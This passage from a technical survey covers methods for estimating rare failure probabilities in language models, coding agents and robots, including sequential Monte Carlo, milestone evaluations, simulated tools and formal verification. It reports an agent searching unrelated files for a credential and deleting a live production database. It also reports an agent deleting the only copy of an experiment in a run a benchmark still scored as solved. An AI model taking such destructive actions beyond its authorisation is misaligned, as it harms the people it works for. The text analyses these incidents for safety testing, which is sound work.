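The experiments so far use small models and few prompts, so they cannot establish how these methods will behave on longer texts. *Reject, Resample, Repeat* (Golowich, Chen and colleagues, 2026) addresses this question with proofs. It covers particle methods, the family that includes sequential Monte Carlo, where each particle is a partial text. Given a language model, a target such as "texts that fail", and an imperfect estimate of the value function, it analyzes how many particles are needed to draw texts that resemble real members of the target.

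Two quantities determine their answer. The first, C, is the largest factor by which a single token can multiply v. The second, D, measures how far the estimated value function distorts the population, and is zero if the estimate is perfect. With N particles and H tokens, the error is at most

H × √(C(D + 1)/N)

The error here is the largest difference, over all events, between an event's probability among the sampled texts and its probability among the real ones. It concerns which failures the method finds, not how accurately it estimates p. But the two variance terms of Weighted Ensemble depend on much the same things. U reflects sudden changes in v, and V reflects a poor score.

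Under this bound, the number of particles needed for a given error grows only with the square of the sequence length H, not exponentially, but it can still be very large. For 1,000 tokens, C = 2 and a perfect value function, the bound requires 200 million particles to guarantee an error of at most 0.1. Far fewer may be enough, but Golowich and colleagues prove that standard sequential Monte Carlo needs a number of particles that grows at least as fast as √H, even with perfect values. The particles interfere with each other because resampling compares each one with the rest of the population.

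Their remedy extends one randomly chosen text at a time and keeps the result with a probability proportional to new value/old value, repeating until it has kept N texts. With perfect values, one particle is enough. With imperfect values, they prove that no fixed number of particles is enough for texts of every length unless the method looks ahead, even if every estimated value is within a factor of 20 of the true value. However, the required number grows extremely slowly. For 10,000 tokens, their formula gives about one particle, so the result limits which guarantees can be proved but gives little indication of how much computation is needed in practice.

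The team also tested whether C and D predict the actual error. They had Qwen3-0.6B write 32 or 64 tokens from one prompt and used 32 particles to try to recover what it would have written from another. The true values are known exactly in this artificial task. The error rose with the distance between the two prompts' outputs, a stand-in for C, and with the inaccuracy of the value estimates.

On mathematics problems, the second relation often reversed, and less accurate value estimates led to more correct answers. Golowich and colleagues suspect that exaggerated values remove wrong attempts more effectively but also lose some kinds of correct solution. That loss is acceptable when one correct answer is enough, but an estimate of failure probability would omit every kind of failure that the population lost. Success at steering models towards good answers is therefore weak evidence that the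 same scores will work well for estimating rare failures.

### A failure that turns on one token

Whether these methods can handle a rare failure depends on the constant C. In a run that fails, v starts at p and ends at 1. If p is 10⁻⁶ and no token more than doubles v, v takes at least 20 tokens to reach 1, and a good score can pick out the promising texts along the way.

The opposite case is the earlier example, in which a wrong token has probability 10⁻⁵ and leads to failure half the time. If all runs look alike until a deletion command that may contain this token, they all have v = 5 × 10⁻⁶ until then, and even a perfect score can't distinguish between them. Sampling the wrong token then multiplies v by 100,000.

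Weighted Ensemble cannot make the model write the token more often. At the step where the token appears, there is effectively one bin with π = α = 1, so the variance formula gives U = 10⁻⁵ × 0.5², or 2.5 × 10⁻⁶. The corresponding figure for direct Monte Carlo is p(1 − p), or about 5 × 10⁻⁶. The gain is at most a factor of 2, even with perfect bins and unlimited checkpoints, and it comes entirely from the coin toss after the wrong token, which is the easier part to estimate. In 99% of experiments with 1,000 walkers, no walker writes the token and the estimate is zero.

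The other methods have the same problem. Transition path sampling has to regenerate the text past the deletion command about 100,000 times before the wrong token appears. The rejection method of Golowich and colleagues must allow for a 100,000-fold jump in value, so it discards about 100,000 extensions for each one it keeps. Twisted sequential Monte Carlo could in principle avoid this, because its proposal can raise the probability of a particular token. But the twist would have to single out that token, which requires either training on failures that contain it or a developer who already suspects it.

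## Software agents that act over many steps

An agent can do serious damage with only a few tokens. On 24 April 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS with a single short command. PocketOS is a small company that provides car-rental firms with software for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking.

### The PocketOS deletion

The sequence of events comes from *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, a post on X by the company's founder, Jer Crane, and from press reports that quote it.

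1. The agent was working in a staging environment, a test version of the software, when it ran into a credential mismatch.
2. It chose to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume and creating it again.
3. It searched for an API token, a string that proves to another service that the caller has permission to act. It found one in a file that had nothing to do with its task.
4. It sent one deletion request to Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider. The volume belonged to the live database, and its backups disappeared with it.

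Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* puts the time at nine seconds. According to Crane, quoted in The Daily WTF's *Empty Pockets*, PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains and did not know that it also authorised every other operation on Railway, including deletion.

Railway agrees on the main point. Abdelwahab writes on the company's blog that the request had a valid token, so the API executed it like any other. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* quotes Railway as saying that deletions through the API took effect at once, but its dashboard gave users 48 hours to undo a deletion. Railway later recovered the data and has since applied the 48-hour delay to all deletions.

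Only the volume's identifier distinguished the agent's request from one to delete a disposable test volume. No further command from the agent could have brought the data back, though Railway could restore it from outside the run. Whether the run counts as a failure therefore depends on whether the definition covers any deletion of a live database or only permanent data loss. With Railway's new delay, the same tokens would have a milder effect.

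A single incident isn't enough to estimate a failure rate, because we don't know how many similar runs ended harmlessly. To estimate one, a tester could pause runs at the credential error, resume thousands of copies from that point, and count how many delete a live resource.

### What a branch has to copy

Each copy must start with all the state that can affect the rest of the run. Most coding agents work in a container, an isolated set of processes with its own file system. A snapshot of the container captures only part of that state.

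| Part of the run | What goes wrong if the copy lacks it | Can a container snapshot restore it? |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript and the harness's own records | The next token has the wrong probabilities | Yes, or the harness can save them separately |
| Files | The agent reads a version that this run never had | Yes |
| Running processes | Servers and half-finished jobs vanish | Only if the snapshot includes memory as well as disk |
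| Databases | Queries return old data or another branch's changes | Only if the database runs inside the container |
| Clocks | Tokens expire, and waiting programs time out | Only if the tester also controls the time that programs read |
| Outside services | Sent emails and deleted volumes stay sent and deleted | No |

Copying too much can also cause problems. A memory snapshot includes the state of any random-number generator in that memory, so all the branches will draw the same random numbers unless the tester reseeds the generator in each branch.

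Outside services are the hardest part. *CASEL* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) sorts an agent's actions into reads, reversible changes, changes that a later action can compensate for, and irreversible changes. Its safety layer can try out a reversible change in a sandbox, but never an irreversible one. The paper reports tests only in a simulation, which assumed that 14% of actions are irreversible. At that rate, 95% of 20-action runs would include at least one irreversible action if actions were independent. Thousands of branches cannot each carry out such an action for real, so the tester needs a stand-in for the service.

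If the irreversible action is itself the failure, the stand-in can simply record the request and end the run. But it must still determine whether the real service would have accepted the request. PocketOS believed its token could only manage domains. A stand-in built on that belief would have refused the deletion, and the test would have recorded no failure.

### Simulated tools

OpenAI has tried using a language model as the stand-in for real tools. Williams and colleagues point out that recreating the exact state of outside systems is often infeasible, while letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. They took about 120,000 runs of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, from the company's employees. GPT-5.5 continued the runs, and GPT-5.4 simulated the responses to its tool calls.

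The simulator could read the original run, so it could return the same result for an identical call and reproduce a temporary service failure. It could also run commands in a container that held the code as it stood at the time and search a database of past tool calls and responses, and it had read-only access to network services.

To measure realism, the researchers showed another instance of GPT-5.4 the shared beginning of a run followed by two endings, one real and one simulated, and asked which was real. It chose the simulated ending as the real one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had no aids and 49.5% when it had all four. If the endings were indistinguishable, the figure would be 50%. When GPT-5.4 was both the original and the replayed model, several kinds of misbehaviour also occurred at similar rates in simulated and real runs.

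This is strong evidence that simulated tools can look ordinary, but a rare failure may depend on an unusual response. Suppose that 99% of simulated endings are indistinguishable from real ones and 1% contain an obvious mistake. The judge would then pick the simulated ending as real in 0.99 × 50% = 49.5% of cases, which matches the measured figure. If p is 10⁻⁶, every failure could lie within that 1%. The sample also included only runs for which OpenAI had the full state of the code, so the result may not apply to runs that are harder to rebuild.

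A simulated tool changes the quantity under estimation. Write E for the real probability of a tool's response, given the run so far, and S for the simulator's. The probability of each failing trajectory is then wrong by a factor of

∏ S(response) / E(response)

where the product covers every response in the run. If a service accepts a dangerous request one time in ten and the simulator accepts it one time in 1,000, the estimate for failures that need this response will be 100 times too low. More runs only bring the estimate closer to the wrong number. Importance weights could correct the error if the tester knew E, but anyone who knew E would hardly need the simulator.

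A simulator can bias the results in either direction. Williams and colleagues note that unexpected tool failures often lead models to misbehave, so a simulator that leaves them out makes the agent look safer than it is. The agent looks less safe than it is if the simulator supplies overpowered tokens too often.

### An invented example in three stages

Suppose that a tester can copy the state faithfully, and consider a chain of events loosely modelled on PocketOS. The probabilities are invented.

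- One run in 100 meets a credential error and starts looking for another token.
- One in 50 of those runs finds a token that works on the live system.
- One in 200 of those uses it to delete a live volume.

The product is 1/100 × 1/50 × 1/200 = 10⁻⁶. The tester starts 10,000 runs, and about 100 begin looking for a token. The tester then starts 10,000 branches from those 100 states, and about 200 find a token that works. Another 10,000 branches from those 200 states produce about 50 deletions. The squared relative errors of the three fractions are 0.0099, 0.0049 and 0.0199. They sum to 0.0347, so the relative error of the product is about 19%. Direct Monte Carlo would need about 29 million full runs to reach the same relative error.

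The 19% error figure holds only if each stage starts from states drawn from the right conditional distribution. The second stage must start from the states in which real runs begin looking for a token, sampled as often as they occur in those runs. It is also accurate only if all these states are about equally risky. If a few of them account for most of the risk, as the drones with reversed sensors did, the true error will be larger.

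Even with perfect sampling, the product covers only one route to the loss. The agent could also delete the live data by running a faulty migration script or clearing a disk, without looking for a token. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, describe a real run in which an agent ran out of disk space and cleared the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment. The benchmark still scored the run as solved. If such routes add 3 × 10⁻⁶ to the probability in the invented example, the true value is 4 × 10⁻⁶, and the staged estimate is only a quarter of that, despite its stated error of 19%.

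A tester can reduce this risk by using the stages to guide the search without making them a condition of failure. Weighted Ensemble, for example, keeps some runs in every occupied bin, so a loss by an unexpected route would still count. Such a loss would rarely appear in the sample, though, because the bins would not steer runs towards it.

### The milestone method

In 2024, Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced a milestone method for estimating how often an agent can complete a dangerous task. They divided the task into ordered milestones, started the agent from a prepared state at each one, and multiplied the success rates.

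In *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024) tested the method on ten tasks that involved running code, using a terminal and solving logic problems. They chose tasks with a clear sequence of steps, which should favour the method. For each task, they estimated the success rate at each milestone from 100 runs, multiplied these rates together, and compared the result with the success rate in 100 complete runs.

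The method worked well when a complete run counted as a success only if the agent gave the right answer at every milestone in order. The true rate fell outside the 97.5% confidence interval for only one task. When only the final answer counted, the true rate fell outside the interval for seven of the ten tasks, and the estimates were consistently too low. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to agents reaching the right answer by routes that skipped or reordered the milestones. Artificial starting states cannot explain the gap, because each stage started from states that the agent had itself reached. Such underestimates would make a dangerous agent look less capable than it is.

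They also examined a method related to importance sampling that Phuong and colleagues proposed for agents that get stuck. At each step, the agent writes several possible continuations, and an expert checks them from most to least probable under the model and picks the first that makes progress. Picking the i-th multiplies the estimated success rate by 1/(i(i + 1)). This factor is at most 1/2, even when almost any continuation would make progress, so ten easy steps reduce the estimate to at most 1/1,024. In tests, the estimates bore little relation to the true success rates. The correct factor would be the usual importance weight.

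### Prepared states and repeated attempts

In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) analyse what a tester can conclude when every run from prepared starting states fails to pass its milestone. Their guarantees require that the prepared states be at least as favourable to the agent as the states it reaches by itself, whatever happened earlier in the run, and the milestone tests do not check this condition.

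Multiplying the failure rates of separate stages can give the wrong probability if the stages share a hidden cause of failure. Suppose that two barriers protect a database and that a configuration error, present in one installation in 1,000, disables both. A tester who tries each barrier separately, using a new random installation each time, will find that each fails one time in 1,000 and multiply the rates to get 10⁻⁶. The true probability is 10⁻³, because an agent that gets past one barrier will always get past the other. Testing the second barrier from states in which real runs had already passed the first would preserve this dependence.

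The risk over many attempts also depends on how much progress a failed attempt erases. Suppose the agent in the earlier invented chain has 100 attempts, each a single try at one stage. If every failure sends it back to the beginning, it has about a 10⁻⁴ probability of completing the chain. If it keeps each stage it has passed, the probability is about 7%. Using a fresh container for every task is close to the first case, while an agent that finds a token and saves it in a notes file for later tasks is closer to the second.

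Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues show the effect using results published by Phuong and colleagues, in which two of Google's Gemini models failed all ten runs at each of a task's four milestones. Under the paper's assumptions, an evaluator can conclude from these results with 97.5% confidence that the chance of completing the task is at most 1% for up to 185 attempts if failures erase all progress, but for only 10 if they erase none.

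### Where long runs go wrong

Splitting works better for failures that build up gradually than for failures caused by a single mistake. Two studies from 2026 support different conclusions about which kind agents usually have.

Rahman and colleagues examined 2,518 runs of agents that repaired software, operated a computer terminal or analysed biological data. Human annotators marked the first mistake in each run. The agent went on to complete the task in only 30.5% of runs, and it never noticed the mistake in 38.5%. Invalid actions were the most common mistakes, but they mostly followed from earlier ones. The mistakes that began a failure were usually in reasoning or planning. A language model classified the mistakes as original or resulting, and a second model agreed with it only moderately well (a Cohen's kappa of 0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

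A step was also 11 to 14 times more likely to be wrong if the step before it was wrong. Hard tasks may explain part of this, because they produce many errors throughout a run. But if dangerous mistakes cluster in the same way, a tester who starts each stage from a clean, prepared transcript will underestimate the risk. For example, if a step goes wrong one time in 1,000 after a correct step and 12 times in 1,000 after a wrong one, the probability of two wrong steps in a row is about 1.2 × 10⁻⁵. Multiplying two rates measured from clean transcripts would give only 10⁻⁶.

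Lee (2026), in *Capable but Unreliable*, studied about 7,000 runs of 22 models on 108 tasks that required tools, and concludes that the failures built up gradually and did not result from one early mistake. Lee compared successful and failed runs of the same model on the same task, measuring how closely the tools in each run matched those that most successful runs used. The two groups showed no detectable difference over the first half of the run. A difference appeared by the three-quarter point and grew towards the end. After one call to an unusual tool, the next call was 22.7 percentage points more likely to be unusual too.

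The measure does not fully support that conclusion. Lee recorded which tools an agent used but not what it did with them, so an agent that deletes the wrong volume with the usual tool would look normal. The measure also has little to compare early in a run, when the agent has used few tools. An early misjudgement like those Rahman and colleagues describe could therefore go undetected until it changes the agent's choice of tools much later.

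Both studies concern common failures (the best model on Lee's tasks succeeded only 38.6% of the time), and rare ones may develop differently. Still, the results of Rahman and colleagues suggest that a general-purpose language model would be a poor way to score runs for splitting. They asked six leading models to find the first mistake in a run, and none found it in more than a third of the software or terminal runs. Scout, a small model they trained for this purpose, did better. When they used it to choose among several attempts at each terminal task, the success rate rose from 81.8% to 90.2%. They did not test it as a score for estimating probabilities.

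### Resampling whole steps

The resampling of partial texts carries over to agents if each move is a complete step, consisting of an action and the environment's response. Hwang, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Monte Carlo*, built such a system in June 2026. It runs 15 copies of an agent in parallel and, at chosen steps, drops some and duplicates others according to their weights. After each step, a run's weight changes by a factor of

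exp(V(new state) − V(old state) + r/β)

Here r is the reward the environment gave in the old state, β sets how strongly rewards count, and V is a second language model's prediction of the rewards from that state on. The agent's own model generates every action, so computing the weights doesn't require token probabilities. The method therefore works with commercial models that don't provide them.

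The method is meant to steer agents towards success. Hwang and colleagues tested it on online shopping, simulated science experiments and a crafting game. They kept the run with the highest reward and compared it with the best of 15 independent runs. With GPT-4.1-mini, the average score on the science tasks rose from 0.616 to 0.673. They did not estimate any failure rates.

If it targeted failure instead of reward, the same method could in principle estimate p, as twisted sequential Monte Carlo does. But V would have to learn from examples of failure, which are scarce when p is small. Poor training data may already have hurt the method in the crafting game, where GPT-5.1 scored 0.889 with the best of 15 independent runs but only 0.790 with Agentic Monte Carlo. Hwang and colleagues suspect that GPT-5.1's runs were too alike for V to learn which ones were promising, so the method sometimes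 dropped good runs.

As of early December 2026, no one appears to have published an estimate of a rare failure probability for a complete tool-using agent. The language-model estimates by Yang and colleagues, by Wang and colleagues and in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* all concern generated text, not actions. Phuong and colleagues came closest, with an upper limit of less than one in 2,700 on the chance that a Gemini agent would complete the four-milestone task in one trial. That limit concerns a capability, comes from a record with no successes, and holds only if the agent has no other way to complete the task. Williams and colleagues suggest that future simulations could oversample the conversations most likely to go wrong and then correct for the oversampling, but they have not tried this.

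## Verifying systems that mix discrete decisions with continuous motion

Developers may not need to estimate the probability of some robot failures, because they can prove that these failures cannot happen whatever the language model writes. This is called formal verification, which uses mathematics to show that every possible run of a system meets a requirement.

### Modes, flows, guards and resets

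The hybrid automaton is the standard model of a machine that makes discrete choices and moves continuously. *The Theory of Hybrid Automata* presents it as a graph whose vertices are modes and whose edges are switches between modes. Each mode has differential equations, called the flow, that govern its motion. A guard is the condition under which a switch may happen, and a reset is a sudden change in the continuous state when it does.

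One example is a delivery robot in a corridor. Its continuous state consists of its speed v and its distance d to the nearest obstacle ahead. A language model reads a description of the scene and selects the robot's mode by writing "go", "stop" or "dock".

| Mode | Flow | Guard | Reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| go | v rises by 1 m/s² up to 2 m/s, and d falls at the rate v | None | None |
| stop | v falls by 4 m/s² until it reaches zero | None | None |
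| dock | The robot creeps forward at up to 0.2 m/s | Charging station within 1 m, v at most 0.2 m/s | v becomes 0 when the robot touches the charger |

The switching diffusions described earlier are hybrid systems too, but their switches happen at known random rates. Here they depend on tokens.

### Enclosing all runs or sampling some

Reachability analysis computes a set that encloses every state the system can enter. The software begins with all possible starting states and moves the whole set forward by a short time step. It enlarges the result slightly to cover numerical error, then adds the outcome of every switch whose guard some state in the set satisfies. It repeats this until the set stops growing or the time limit is up. If R is the final set, the system is safe when

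R ∩ Unsafe = ∅

which means that R contains no unsafe state, such as d = 0 with the robot still moving. No algorithm can decide for every hybrid automaton whether it can enter a given state, so R is usually larger than it needs to be. If R avoids the unsafe states, the system is safe. If it touches them, the danger may be real or may come from the enlargement.

Statistical model checking samples runs instead. It simulates the system N times and checks each run against a formal requirement, usually one in temporal logic. This is direct Monte Carlo with a guarantee about the error. If p̂ is the share of runs that violate the requirement and p the true probability, then

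P(|p̂ − p| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2Nε²)

Estimating a probability with an error below one percentage point and 95% confidence takes about 18,400 runs. The French research institute Inria demonstrates its tool Plasma Lab on a simulated engine whose sensors fail at random. The air–fuel ratio must never stay at zero for a full second during the first 100 seconds. Plasma Lab estimated the probability of meeting this requirement at between 0.873 and 0.975, with 99% confidence. According to the formula, an interval that wide takes about 1,000 runs.

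*Statistical Model Checking for Stochastic Hybrid Systems* (2012) extended another such tool, UPPAAL-SMC, to automata whose continuous variables follow differential equations, and left rare events to future work. *Tools at the Frontiers of Quantitative Verification* (2024) explains that exhaustive methods, unlike sampling, are unaffected by how rare an event is but scale poorly with the number of states. A language model makes this scaling problem worse, because an exhaustive method needs a description of everything the model might do after every possible text, whereas sampling can run the real model inside the simulation.

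### Proving safety for every choice

The main way around this is to leave the language model's behaviour out of the proof. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of verification methods, describes systems that embed the model as a "non-deterministic oracle". The oracle may return any permitted answer at any time, and the proof assigns no probabilities to the answers. A proof that no sequence of answers leads to a collision therefore holds whatever tokens the model generates.

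The delivery robot as described would fail this test at once, because the model could choose "go" in front of a wall. The designer therefore adds a brake with its own distance sensor, which overrides the language model. The distance the robot needs to stop is

v × delay + v²/(2b)

where b is the deceleration. At 2 m/s, with a delay of 0.5 s and braking at 4 m/s², this is 1 m + 0.5 m = 1.5 m. Suppose that the brake triggers at 1.6 m from a fixed obstacle. The robot covers at most 1 m during the delay, because no mode exceeds 2 m/s, and at most 0.5 m while braking. It stops at least 10 cm short of the obstacle, whichever tokens the model samples. The delay must include everything between the moment the robot crosses the 1.6 m line and the moment the brakes take hold, including the gap between two sensor readings.

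A fixed trigger of 1.6 m would also keep the robot from reaching its charger. Basing the trigger on the current speed would help, but the robot could then brake too late. At 0.2 m/s, the formula gives a stopping distance of 10.5 cm. If the model switched from "dock" to "go" just as the brake triggered, the robot would accelerate for half a second, reach 0.7 m/s, and need about 29 cm in total to stop. A proof that allows any choice at any moment reveals this mistake. Ten thousand test runs would miss it if the model never switched during that half second.

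The brake needs an exception for the charger, since docking requires contact. If the brake switches off whenever the model outputs "dock", a single wrong token can disable the brake in front of a person. The exception should instead depend on a separate sensor that recognises the charger.

*Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (2016) covers moving obstacles, with proofs checked in the theorem prover KeYmaera. While a robot brakes from speed v at deceleration b, an obstacle with top speed V can come closer by V × v/b, so the robot has to start braking sooner. The theorem guarantees that no collision happens while the robot is moving, which the paper calls passive safety. Someone can still walk into the robot once it has stopped. A stricter version also requires the robot to leave the obstacle enough room to stop.

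Developers have only recently applied such guarantees to language models. *Safe LLM-Controlled Robots with Formal Guarantees via Reachability Analysis* (2025) notes that earlier systems of this kind relied on testing or checking the result afterwards.

### What the braking proof assumes

The proof is about a model of the robot. It holds for the real robot only as long as the numbers do.

| Situation | Distance needed to stop |
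|---|---|
| As assumed | 1.5 m |
| A wet floor halves the deceleration to 2 m/s² | 2.0 m |
| A busy processor lengthens the delay to 0.8 s | 2.1 m |
| The robot is moving at 3 m/s | 2.6 m |
| A person walks towards the robot at 1.5 m/s | 3.0 m |

With a trigger at 1.6 m, the robot could hit something in every situation except the first. On the wet floor, the impact speed would be about 1.3 m/s.

The proof also assumes that the sensor detects every obstacle, including glass doors, and never overstates the distance by more than the 10 cm margin. This assumption is much stronger for a robot that has only a camera. Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic*, point out that such a robot needs an extra classifier or detector even to judge whether it is near an obstacle, and that this component can be brittle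 or badly calibrated. They propose comparing the vector that a vision network computes for the current image with the vectors for reference images of the obstacle. The robot counts as near if the distance between the vectors is below a threshold, which they set using held-out examples. This can bound the error rate on new images that resemble those examples, but it does not guarantee that every judgement is right, so a braking proof that relied on it would no longer cover every run.

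The list of modes must also be complete. If the language model can run commands on the robot's computer, it might raise the speed limit or restart the program that controls the brake, and neither action is in the table of modes. PocketOS made a similar mistake when it assumed that its token could only manage web domains. The brake is safest on hardware that the agent cannot reach.

Finally, the proof covers only collisions. A robot that delivers the wrong medicine to a patient may keep a perfect distance from every wall.

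### Why a worst-case proof gives no failure frequency

If the proof is correct, a collision can happen only when one of its assumptions fails, so

P(collision) ≤ P(at least one assumption fails)

The proof gives no value for the right-hand side, so someone has to measure how often floors are wet and how often sensors miss glass. The proof may still be progress, because manufacturers can test thousands of brakes and sensors, whereas the probability of a rare token sequence is hard to measure.

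A failed proof does not show how often failures occur either. Without the brake, the analysis immediately finds a collision in which the model keeps choosing "go". It finds the same collision whether the real model would do this once in ten runs or once in a billion.

Verification can also combine the two kinds of uncertainty by assigning probabilities to the hardware's behaviour and allowing any sequence of choices by the language model. *Safety Verification for Probabilistic Hybrid Systems* (2012) describes how to verify systems with random behaviour by building on tools for systems without it. When the model's choices are unrestricted, the natural result is an upper bound, which is the failure probability under the worst possible sequence of choices. Suppose the brake fails independently once in 100,000 activations and a run allows up to 100 activations. In the worst case, the model keeps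 driving at obstacles and needs the brake all 100 times, so the bound is about 10⁻³. If the real model needs the brake once in every 100 runs, the true probability is about 10⁻⁷. The bound is correct but 10,000 times too high, and tightening it requires data on what the model actually does.

### Rare faults in a fuel controller

When engineers know the rate of every random event in a hybrid system, they can estimate the failure frequency itself. In *Rare-Event Verification for Stochastic Hybrid Systems*, Zuliani, Baier and Clarke (2012) combined statistical model checking with importance sampling for systems modeled as Simulink diagrams. They used the cross-entropy method to choose the proposal distribution. Angell et al. and Kim et al. later applied the same method to language models.

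The usual version of that method raises a threshold in stages. Zuliani and Clarke, in *Statistical Model Checking and Rare Events*, a set of slides, explain why this fails here. A run either violates the requirement or does not, so there are no intermediate thresholds. They begin instead with fault rates high enough to make violations common, and weight the violating runs back to the original rates. The new mean time to a fault is then

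Σ (weight × time to fault) / Σ weight

where both sums run over the violating runs.

Their example is a fuel controller with three sensors, each of which has a fault once an hour on average. A violation occurs if the fuel flow stays at zero for one second at some point within 100 seconds. They first ran 100 simulations with mean times to a fault of 7, 8 and 9 seconds. The method then set these times to about 2.0, 1.0 and 1.7 seconds, and 1,000 weighted runs gave an estimated violation probability of 9.2 × 10⁻¹⁵. Direct Monte Carlo would need about 10¹⁶ runs to estimate a probability that small to within 10%.

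The slides give no error for this estimate, and a rough calculation suggests that it is too low. At the original rates, about 8% of runs contain at least one fault, so a violation this rare must require several faults close together. Those faults can come at any point in the 100 seconds, usually with no earlier faults. At the altered rates, the three sensors together have about two faults per second, so the probability of ten seconds without a fault is about one in a billion. If the altered rates applied throughout each run, the sampled violations would either happen in the first few seconds or follow many extra faults, which would make their weights negligible. The estimate would then omit violations from most of the 100 seconds, an example of the under-coverage that Yang and colleagues describe. Raising the rates for only a few seconds, at a random point in each run, would avoid the problem.

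### Fitting a Markov chain to an agent's runs

Zuliani and Clarke knew how often the sensors failed. No one knows the equivalent rates for a language model's decisions, so several groups estimate them from recorded runs. They assign every moment of a run to one of a few states and count how often each state follows each other state. These counts define a finite Markov chain, in which the probability of the next state depends only on the current one. A program can then calculate the probability of reaching an unsafe state without sampling.

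*ProbGuard* (2025) defines the states by yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether the agent is in the kitchen. In its example, the agent turned the stove on in 31 of 184 recorded transitions from one state, which gives a probability of 16.85%. With only 31 cases, the relative standard error is about 16%, even if the chain describes the agent perfectly.

*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) presents a tool called TraceToChain that forms the states automatically by clustering similar steps, and adds two final states, success and failure. Let s be the vector of starting probabilities, Q the matrix of transition probabilities between ordinary states, and r the vector of probabilities of moving from each state directly to failure. Then

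P(failure) = s (I − Q)⁻¹ r

The inverse matrix holds the expected number of visits to each state, so the formula multiplies that number by the chance that a visit ends in failure.

In tests on seven sets of runs, the tool's prediction of how many runs would succeed within a given number of steps was off by at most 0.053. The largest error is 53,000 times as large as a failure probability of 10⁻⁶, though some of it is noise from using only 200 test runs per set. The runs were also synthetic, generated by a program that was itself a Markov chain, so the tests measure only how well the tool recovers a chain that exists. They leave out the most important error, which comes from treating a real agent as a Markov chain. The paper acknowledges that its tests do not prove that real agents behave like Markov chains.

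If every recorded run is complete, the overall failure probability computed from a fitted chain is exactly the fraction of runs that failed, which is also the direct Monte Carlo estimate. The two match because the fitted chain reproduces the average number of visits to each state and the share of those visits that ended in failure. If no run failed, both estimates are zero.

TraceToChain avoids zero probabilities by adding one imaginary observation of every possible transition. In a chain with m ordinary states, the probability of moving directly from a state with c recorded visits to failure is therefore at least 1/(c + m + 2). Suppose 200 runs all succeed, each taking ten steps spread evenly over five states. Each state then has 400 visits and a 1/407 probability of leading directly to failure, so the chain predicts that about 2.4% of runs will fail. That prediction comes entirely from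 the imaginary observations. After a million successful runs, it would still be about 5 × 10⁻⁶, which is higher than the rule of three's 95% upper bound of 3 × 10⁻⁶.

A chain can estimate the probability of a failure that was never recorded if each step of the failure appears in the records, even if no single run contains them all. The estimate then depends entirely on the assumption that the next state depends only on the current one. Suppose that a robot passes a wet-floor sign in one run in 100. In every run, it then plans its route and chooses a speed. It drives fast in half of the runs without a sign, but in only one in 10,000 of the runs with one. The probability that it passes a sign and then drives fast is therefore 10⁻⁶. In a chain with the states "sign", "plan" and "fast", the "plan" state doesn't record whether there was a sign, so the chain multiplies 0.01 by about 0.5 and gives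 0.005, which is 5,000 times too high. When one mistake makes the next more likely, the estimate can be too low instead.

TraceToChain tests for such dependence by checking whether a chain that also uses the previous state fits the data better. With enough data, this test would reveal the sign's influence. But if the robot checks its battery between planning and choosing a speed, the sign is too far back for either chain to capture. A second test compares how long successful runs take, so rare failures hardly affect it.

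Other groups query the language model directly instead of using recorded runs. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (2025) describes each state to the model in a prompt, reads the chosen action from its answer, and adds only the states that can follow that action. The program Storm then checks the result against the requirement. The method fixes the random seeds so that the same prompt always produces the same answer, which makes the check exact for one fixed set of answers. A wrong answer with a probability of 10⁻⁵ will almost certainly be missing from that set. The method also assumes that the model receives only the current state, whereas most agents receive the record of everything they have done.

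*Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (2025) builds a Markov chain from a language model's outputs. A chain could keep the token probabilities by using partial texts as its states, but there are too many partial texts to list. Leaving out unlikely tokens would reduce the number of states, but it would also exclude every failure that occurs only through an unlikely token.

### Whether robot models can be shown to reason about physics

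A vision-language-action model outputs motions directly, so it has no short list of modes. In their June paper *Position*, Chen, Manchester and Chen (2026) argue that such models "cannot be verified to perform physical reasoning". They are concerned with whether benchmark results can show why a model succeeds. Elsewhere in this section, "verified" refers to proof that a robot meets a safety requirement, which they do not discuss.

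Chen and colleagues distinguish a robot model's semantic ability to recognise a cup and understand the instruction from its physical ability to choose a motion that suits the cup's weight, friction and shape. Developers build these robot models on vision-language models, which learn from still images and text. Chen and colleagues argue that no amount of this data can teach a model how objects respond to force, because two cups can look identical but differ in weight. They also argue that a success rate does not show whether a robot succeeded through semantic ability, physical ability or a close match between the test and the training data. Nor does it show whether an improvement came from the internet data or the robot data. Developers nonetheless often take higher success rates as evidence that knowledge from the internet has made the robot better at physical tasks. Benchmarks also leave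 out impossible and unsafe instructions, so they cannot show whether training on robot data has destroyed the original model's ability to recognise such instructions.

The point about success rates is sound, but it does not support the title. Chen and colleagues themselves write that the assumption is not "untestable in principle", and they propose tests that vary the physical conditions while keeping the task the same. For example, a tester could fill half of a set of identical opaque cups with sand and give the robot the same instruction each time. If the robot lifts 95 of 100 empty cups and 40 of 100 full ones, the difference has a physical cause, because the images and instructions were the same. A few hundred trials would be enough to detect a difference that large.

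The claim that the model cannot have learned physics is even weaker, because it applies only to the vision-language model before training on robot data. Recordings of robots show what happens after a push or a grasp, and the paper lists them as a possible source of physical understanding. GR00T N1, one of the systems it discusses, also receives signals from the robot's own body, which could reveal a cup's weight once the robot starts to lift it.

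The braking proof holds whether or not the model understands friction, and a tester can measure a failure rate by counting dropped cups without knowing why they fell. The cause matters when someone applies that rate to other conditions. A drop rate measured with empty cups may be far too low for full ones, even if the two look identical on camera, so the reference distribution has to specify weights and surfaces as well as images and instructions.

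## Searching for failures of robots in simulation

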